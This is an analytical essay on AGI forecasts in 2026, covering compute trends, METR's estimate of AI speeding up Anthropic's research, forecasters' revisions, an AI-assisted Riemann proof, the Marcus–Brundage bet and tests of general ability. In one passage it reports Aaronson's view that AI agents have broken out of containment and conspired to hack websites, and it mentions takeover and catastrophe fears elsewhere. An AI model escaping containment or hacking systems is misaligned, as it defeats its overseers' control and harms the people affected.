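The compute column in the table shows a similar pattern. While compute grows fivefold a year, the chance of AGI is about 1% a year. After 2030, with compute growing 1.6-fold a year, it would be about 0.3%. Almost all of the fall comes from the slower growth, since a tenfold increase in compute would take nearly five years instead of 17 months. The three extra failures reduce the chance per trial only from 1.45% to 1.39%. The argument therefore depends on compute being the main cause of progress, and very little on the failures.

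METR's November report is the best evidence against that assumption, because METR ruled out faster compute growth as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. If AI systems can speed up the search for better methods, progress could continue after compute growth slows. But researchers also need compute to test their methods. Wiblin inferred from Anthropic's documents that the company considers compute more important to its research than staff. If so, a chip shortage would slow both training and the search for better training methods.

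Companies could also get more out of the compute they already have. AI systems complete the longest tasks they can manage for about 3% of what a person would charge, so a company could let a model think for about 30 times as long and still pay no more than it would for a person. Wiblin expects this to give a single jump in performance, probably not a very large one, before progress returned to its old rate. That jump might be enough to reach AGI if models were already close in 2030.

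AGI could also be missing in 2030 because companies or governments chose to slow down. Wang says Meta delayed its Muse model for months over safety, and several companies have said they want the ability to coordinate a pause. If developers deliberately hold back in a given year, a missing breakthrough that year should change a forecast less than it otherwise would.

### How forecasters changed their minds

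The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its old model had, largely because the researchers now expected less help from AI before that point. Gary Marcus saw the later dates as a vindication. He wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027 and that even Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, no longer expected it this decade.

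Within months, the group reversed direction and moved its forecasts earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defined an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for their work. Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that he now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, so ten doublings would take 40 months instead of 55. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years of work to one. That change removes about one and a half doublings, or six months at the faster rate.

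By August the researchers had become less happy relying on time horizons, since nobody knows how long a horizon would be enough. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on revenue and on uplift, which is how much faster AI makes a company's programmers. They extrapolate uplift minus one, so an increase from 1.2 times normal speed to 1.4 counts as one doubling. Their dates moved only slightly earlier.

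The largest change came on 10 November, five days after METR published its report. METR had attributed perhaps 80% of Anthropic's roughly twofold acceleration to AI, which makes AI's own contribution about a 1.7-fold speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. They all now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

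The group moved its dates each time because of coding tasks, programmers' speed and benchmark scores, not because discoveries had arrived or failed to arrive. It published its most dramatic change ten days before the Riemann proof.

The November update is only as reliable as METR's estimate. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the redactions cover most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, and that METR admits readers have to rely on its judgment more than they should. Mother Jones reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed with critics that people urgently need more and better evidence. There is also evidence against the forecast. Naam calculates that the length of the real research tasks OpenAI's agents can do at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied.

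In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks many people were correcting an old mistake, since the companies had been describing this acceleration for months. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz's earlier post on the report. In the example with Bayes' rule, a forecaster who had taken the companies' statements seriously would have updated earlier and had less reason to update in November.

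Other prominent forecasters also shortened their timelines during 2026. Wiblin's overall estimate became about a year earlier between January and July, mainly because of useful agents, fast-growing revenue and signs that AI was speeding up research. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) tracks Hassabis's forecast from five to ten years away in December 2025, to around 2030 in May, and then to 2028 or 2029. This is a big change because his definition is strict and includes inventing new theories. He has said that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments and economists take the subject seriously, which makes his dates a little harder to interpret as forecasts.

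Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined OpenAI's board, wrote in March that there were no longer strong quantitative signs that transformative AI wasn't coming soon, and that forecasters were "flying blind". By November he thought there was a reasonable chance of a catastrophe within six months. Mother Jones notes that such a short timeline is still unusual, even among people who worry about AI takeover.

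### After the Riemann proof

Legg's change of forecast is the easiest to connect with the mathematics. On 16 September, eight days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. VentureBeat reports that he moved his timeline forward on 25 November, after keeping it steady for many years. The Riemann proof had appeared five days earlier, but METR's report had also come out that month, so the timing alone doesn't show which persuaded him. It would be a little surprising if the proof did, because his definition of minimal AGI doesn't include proving theorems.

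Elon Musk's claim of superintelligence was the strongest, but El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he did not name the model or give specific evidence.

Traders also reacted strongly. Mowshowitz quotes Patrick McKenzie, a writer on finance and technology, on a market about whether anyone will settle P versus NP before 2028. Its price rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week. By Bayes' rule, a move from 5% to 50% requires evidence that is 19 times as likely if the problem will be settled by then as if it won't. The Riemann proof and the proofs of Valiant's related conjecture might justify that, but Mowshowitz thinks the old price was too low, and he is probably right. He considers the market's 16% chance of a verified solution by the end of 2026 too high.

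The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its experts months before the autumn's results, so we can't infer from their median of 2050 how they would weigh those results.

### How far forecasts of the mathematics missed

On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, the forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was near 2035 just before Alpöge's announcement. As late as July it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz notes that many users don't keep their predictions current, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though still far later than 2026. Understanding AI reports that Terence Tao had recently suggested an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and that superforecasters, people with unusually good records on such questions, gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

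Claude's forecast was worse. It put the chance of such an effort succeeding within 40 days at 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz thinks its biggest mistake was overlooking that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

Some of these misses are worse than others. Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single surprise doesn't prove the superforecasters reasoned badly. Someone who gave the same event 50% should gain credibility relative to them by a factor of five, which is useful but not overwhelming. A median date of 2035 doesn't rule out an early proof either. If the chance were the same every year, that median would imply about a 7% chance within the next year and a little under 1% in any 40 days. Claude's answer was much harder to defend because it was well below even that.

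The errors were all in the same direction, but this is partly because people notice a forecast more when a famous event has just contradicted it. Little is written about the Millennium problems that AI has failed to solve. It would also be a mistake to move every AGI forecast several years earlier because of the Riemann hypothesis, since forecasters may only have underestimated how well mathematics suits current training methods.

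The misses are more useful for deciding how to treat an absence. Wiblin, who had once predicted a renaissance in AI mathematics, said in July 2026 that it hadn't happened, "at least not yet", and that he was a little surprised. The Navier–Stokes problem was solved about two months later. Results had been scarce until shortly before they became common, as the p^n formula would suggest for any long task. So a world headed for AGI by 2030 could easily have produced no breakthroughs by the end of 2025. If the forecaster in the example had given that absence an 80% chance in such a world, instead of 50%, the estimate would have fallen only from 40% to 37%.

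The same reasoning applies to fields where discoveries are still missing. A new drug needs years of trials, so the lack of one at the end of 2026 would be almost equally likely whether or not AGI was near, and should hardly change a forecast. A test of whether an AI system can run a café sensibly takes only a few months, and developers have strong commercial reasons to want a system that can. If AI systems still can't do this in 2028, that will be much stronger evidence against AGI by 2030 than the lack of a new drug at the end of 2026.

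## Signs of general progress that were named in advance, and how they stand

Running a café sensibly is one possible sign of general progress. Sceptics and enthusiasts have proposed many others, and a few wrote theirs down early enough that people can check them now.

### What makes a sign useful

A sign is most useful if someone named it before anyone knew the result, if general progress makes it much more likely than narrow progress does, and if developers can't easily train a model to produce it.

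Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have taken it as a warning if AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites and solved Millennium problems. He thinks all this has now happened, and he is tired of people who respond to each event by naming something else that AI hasn't done. But he is describing a general attitude from memory, so no particular person can be held to it. A bet by the mathematician Olle Häggström is better documented. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, links to a September 2025 video in which he bet that AI would be involved if anyone solved the Riemann hypothesis soon.

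A sign named in advance can still be a poor test of general progress. *2025 in AI predictions*, a forum review of old forecasts, includes programmer Victor Taelin's bet that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. He was wrong about 2025. AI systems now write Lean proofs that few programmers could match, but most people still wouldn't call them AGI.

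The Riemann hypothesis has a similar weakness. Understanding AI connects its reputation as a warning sign with Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI asked to prove it turns the solar system into computing hardware. Bostrom used the hypothesis as a task for a machine that was already extremely powerful, not as a test of whether a machine had become that powerful.

Bayes' rule shows how much evidence different signs provide. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and the last two columns show how a forecaster should change the odds that progress is general.

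| Sign | Chance if progress is general | Chance if it is narrow | If the sign appears | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score on a test that developers can train for | 90% | 80% | odds × 1.1 | odds × 0.5 |
| Good work on an unfamiliar, messy task | 60% | 10% | odds × 6 | odds × 0.44 |
| Companies need no people for any decision | 20% | 1% | odds × 20 | odds × 0.81 |

The last sign would be very strong evidence, but it would arrive too late to help a forecaster, and its absence means little in the meantime.

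### The Marcus–Brundage bet

In December 2024 Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality.

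At those stakes, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

A panel of judges will decide. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but developers may adapt a system to each task with modest resources, for example $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks. A task can count as feasible even if no company has attempted it. The assessments below are estimates from public evidence, not rulings by the judges.

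| Task | Reading in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Unclear |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the text | Probably feasible |
| Write obituaries of New York Times quality without invented facts | Unclear |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Partly met, for small games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Probably feasible, since software can check citations |
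| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Unclear, because "bug-free" is a strict standard |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | Not met |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Not met |
| Make Nobel-calibre, paradigm-shifting discoveries with little or no human help | Not met |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably feasible |

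Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the tasks, so AI has to manage at least one of the book, the screenplay and the discovery. A reader commented under the bet that these three go well beyond AGI and that Marcus had probably got a good deal. Because they are so hard, the bet is a demanding test of full AGI but a poor test of Legg's minimal version.

Writing seems the least promising of the three. In late November, Zvi still called AIs "remarkably bad" at it. *hurtling through 2026*, a forum post that scored its author's predictions for the year, found the same split between checkable and open-ended work. Several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, but none had made an original text game offering ten hours of first-rate play from a one-paragraph prompt. Two AI models made the judgment about the game, so it's weaker evidence than the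 exam results.

Mowshowitz's *AI #191* reports that 58% of Anthropic's staff expected Claude to make a Nobel Prize-level discovery by 2027, a figure Mowshowitz thought was far too low. Even if those employees are right, the bet also requires that people contribute almost nothing. Alpöge's guidance of Claude would probably have disqualified the Riemann proof.

The proof-conversion task is closest to the recent results. After Daniel Litt raised concerns about the original wording, Marcus and Brundage limited it to proofs that build on existing formal libraries, or that can be connected to them with a little extra reading. A system has to convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas. Litt had separately bet on whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal, and Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reported in August 2026 that he had conceded.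 That bet was only about mathematics, so his concession is little evidence of generality.

Marcus has conceded nothing, and wrote in September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. A participant reproduced his post in gleem's Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. This may only mean that nobody had run a proper test. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof amazing but denied that it meant AGI had arrived, and did not mention the bet. He noted that he had predicted in 2024 that formal checking would help mathematics more than other fields, and he has been right about this so far. His complaint that the proof was inelegant looks weaker now, because it relied on the joke figure of 250,000 pages and, according to Zvi, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Lean version from 17.4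 million lines to 76,000.

### "A Bear Case"

In *A Bear Case*, a broader sceptical forecast published in March 2025, the forum writer Thane Ruthenis predicted that no known method would lead to AGI. Ruthenis expected reinforcement learning to make models reliable at particular tasks, but thought the gains would not carry over much to fields where answers are hard to check. On this view, a model might do one task very well and fail at a similar one, because it mostly succeeded when the solution was close to one in its training data.

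Ruthenis did not expect longer reasoning to lead to "math being solved", and wrote that if it did, the rest of the forecast might be invalid. Whether that condition has been met depends on what "solved" means. AI has helped to prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics, so the forecast was clearly too pessimistic about the field. But Astra failed on 66 of the 68 Erdős problems, so one could reasonably deny that math is solved.

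Other parts have mixed records:

- Ruthenis expected reports of AI making innovations by itself to prove misleading or cherry-picked. This was wrong about the unit distance disproof but is still a sensible warning about claims such as Anthropic's enzyme system.
- Ruthenis thought software agents still broke down once a project became complex enough. By the end of that year, agents had become useful for long programming projects.
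- The post predicted that GPT-6 would bring only subtle improvements and meaningless benchmark jumps. Astra did much more than that, but the prediction was about scaling up pretraining, and outsiders don't know how much pretraining contributed to Astra.
- The claim that training won't carry over to fields without easy checking is still open. METR's judgment tasks support it, as does the 3% completion rate on AA-Briefcase's simulated office projects.

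Ruthenis does not appear to have conceded publicly. Ruthenis's main forecast was that language models would still be tools in the 2030s, so it can't be proven wrong until someone builds AGI or something close to it.

One commenter complained about this. Ruthenis would apparently change position if a model finished a Pokémon game at the first attempt, solved coding or made people superfluous for decisions, and the commenter thought a model that could do any of this would practically be AGI already. Another participant agreed that the remaining tests were close to AGI, but defended Ruthenis for not relying on easier ones that might fall to a narrow system. The price, this participant admitted, is that we may not see AGI coming until the last moment. (A third asked why on earth Pokémon would require AGI.)

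### A definition with a score

In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published *A Definition of AGI* with a large group of co-authors that included Marcus. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Using a psychological theory of human intelligence, they divided this into ten abilities worth 10 points each:

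- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them
- vision
- hearing
- speed

GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, because the definition requires only what an educated adult can do, so proving the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't raise its score. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, since neither could keep learning from experience as a person does. A model that scores zero there can't score above 90% overall.

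The results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that newer models would score higher for reasoning about new problems. Improvement in their memory is harder to judge. A harness can save notes and summaries, but Hendrycks and his co-authors regard such methods as compensating for missing memory. In July, before Astra, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether models improve over repeated attempts at a complex board game, and reported that they struggled to learn from experience.

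Adding up ten scores can also hide a serious gap. An employee who performs brilliantly each day but remembers nothing from the day before may be less useful than an average one, whatever their total score. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, cites the Hendrycks definition for a different requirement, that an AGI should be robust and generalise reliably outside chosen tests. A high total wouldn't show that a system meets this requirement, because developers can train for many of the ten abilities separately. The definition sets no deadline, so there is no missed forecast to concede.

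### Models that know only the past

Demis Hassabis has proposed a test that would be harder to train for. A developer would train a model only on text from before 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity. Einstein did so in 1915, which showed that the discovery was possible with the knowledge of the time. A model that made it would have done more than solve a problem someone else had stated.

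A few people have built models of this kind. Daniel Göttlich and colleagues trained the Ranke-4B family on historical text, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, mainly to help historians study how people once wrote and thought. Michael Hla trained a small model on text from before 1900 and gave it observations from famous physics experiments. The model sometimes produced statements that resembled later ideas, for example that light comes in definite quantities of energy. Hla thought it was too small to reason properly.

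In April 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They gave it examples of programs in Python, a language invented about sixty years after its cutoff, and it could solve some very simple problems. For example, given a function that encoded a message by shifting its letters, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is a small achievement, but it shows a model applying an example to something that did not exist when its training text was written. It did far worse on programming overall than a comparable model trained on the modern web.

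None of these models has rediscovered a major theory, but that is very weak evidence that language models can't. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training talkie took about 2×10^22 FLOP. That is roughly the amount at which GPT-3 models began to get any three-digit sums right, and about 25,000 times less than the largest known training run. Developers can't close the gap just by buying more chips, because people wrote far less before 1931 than they have since.

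A success would be hard to interpret because later knowledge can leak into the training data. Libraries misdate books, and reprints of old works often have modern introductions and footnotes. If only one token in 10,000 came from such material, talkie's training data would include 26 million tokens of later text, or about as much as 260 books of 100,000 tokens each. Levine and his colleagues filtered for this, but talkie could still give some facts about the Second World War. If a developer uses a modern model to write practice conversations or grade answers, that model can pass on later ideas too. The person who writes the prompt can also do part of a physicist's work for the model, for example by choosing the one puzzling experiment that led to quantum theory.

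Unsolved problems avoid the leak because nobody has written down the answers. The mathematical results of 2026 therefore settle part of what the test was meant to find out, by showing that models can go beyond their training data, at least when someone has already posed the question. They don't show whether a model would have thought of the question Einstein asked.

### One ability or many

If AI is improving in general, a model that is better than others in one field should usually be better in most. Researchers can test this by giving many models many tests and calculating how much of the variation a single common factor explains. Suppose there are m tests and every pair of them has a correlation of r. The largest common factor then explains this share of the variation:

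share = (1 + (m − 1)r) / m

With ten tests, the share is 73% if their correlation is 0.7, 28% if it is 0.2, and 10% if the tests are unrelated.

In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that one factor explained about 80% of the variation among publicly available models on standard benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues had earlier favoured three factors, which they described as reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes a single factor, so a rise in the index can't confirm that a single factor exists.

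A large common factor doesn't prove that skills carry over from one field to another. If a company trains its models separately on law, chemistry and chess, and spends more on each every year, its newer models will beat its older ones in all three. The scores will be highly correlated even if teaching the models chemistry doesn't improve their chess. To reduce this problem, researchers can compare models with similar release dates and training compute, and include tests that no developer has trained for.

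Alexandr Wang's argument depends on something like a single factor behind models' abilities. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he thinks models had enough raw intelligence for everyday engineering and business once they did well on the AIME exam in late 2024. If so, intelligence has not been the main obstacle for two years, and proving a harder theorem doesn't show that the other obstacles are gone. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz found OpenAI's newer Astra 6.2 more intelligent than what came before but worse in many ways that affect its usefulness, and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most things. This is one user's impression, but we would not expect it if a single factor were behind all these abilities.

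*ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* reports that Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, a more moderate change than Wang's. Evidence would justify that change if it were about 1.9 times as likely to appear if AGI is coming by 2028 as if it isn't.

Training experiments can directly test whether gains in one field transfer to others. A researcher trains a model in one field, tests it before and after in both that field and fields left out of the training, and compares the gains. If the model improves by 30 points in mathematics, where it was trained, and by 6 in an untrained field, about a fifth of the gain has carried over, although points on different tests are only roughly comparable.

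Huan and colleagues tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to other fields in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). Most of the reasoning models they examined had improved in mathematics without improving much elsewhere. They then trained one model on mathematics alone in two ways. Reinforcement learning also improved the model in other fields, while imitating written solutions often made it worse outside mathematics. This is encouraging for people who expect skills to transfer, since reinforcement learning produced much of the recent progress, but the model had only 14 billion parameters. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude or Astra, because their developers train them in every field they can. A company would have to leave a field out of training on purpose and publish the result.

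OpenAI has begun to publish a different general measure, the perplexity of its base models, and suggests using it to help pace AI development. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. It covers all kinds of text, so it is hard to improve by training on one type of problem. But like any measure of pretraining alone, it misses much of what changed after 2024.

### Six signs to watch

People still choose most of the problems. VentureBeat writes that they also supply the initial strategies, although one of the people who recently used AI to settle combinatorial conjectures was a 16-year-old working from her laptop. Häggström mentions a colleague who dismissed the Riemann proof because no AI had posed a question of comparable importance, which Häggström considers moving the goalposts. That would be true if the colleague had earlier asked only for a proof, but Hassabis had asked for a breakthrough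 conjecture in January, ten months before Alpöge's announcement. Posing such a question is a legitimate sign of progress for anyone who named it in advance, though a very hard one to meet, since few mathematicians have done so either.

There are early hints that models can form new concepts. ARC Prize found that Astra described unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, was pleased by this and said the key question was how robust it is. The games are small and their rules never change, so it would be much stronger evidence if a model formed a useful concept in a real science.

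| Sign | If progress is general | If progress is narrow | Reading in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem unaided | Models pose questions that specialists take up | People keep supplying the questions | Mostly absent |
| Forming new concepts | Other researchers adopt a model's idea in their own work | Models recombine known methods | Early hints in games and mathematics |
| Learning from few examples | Quick mastery of unfamiliar tasks, with lasting improvement | Quick mastery only of small, rule-based tasks | Strong on ARC-AGI-3, weak on EBR-bench before Astra |
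| Transfer to fields without automatic checking | Judgment and strategy improve along with mathematics | The gap between them persists or widens | Some transfer to physics calculations, little to judgment |
| Reliability over weeks | Models finish long, messy projects and learn from mistakes | Success falls sharply as projects get longer and messier | Good on some programming projects, poor in business |
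| Falling cost per finished task | Costs fall for messy work too, including human checking and corrections | Costs fall mainly where software can check the result | Clear on benchmarks, little public evidence elsewhere |
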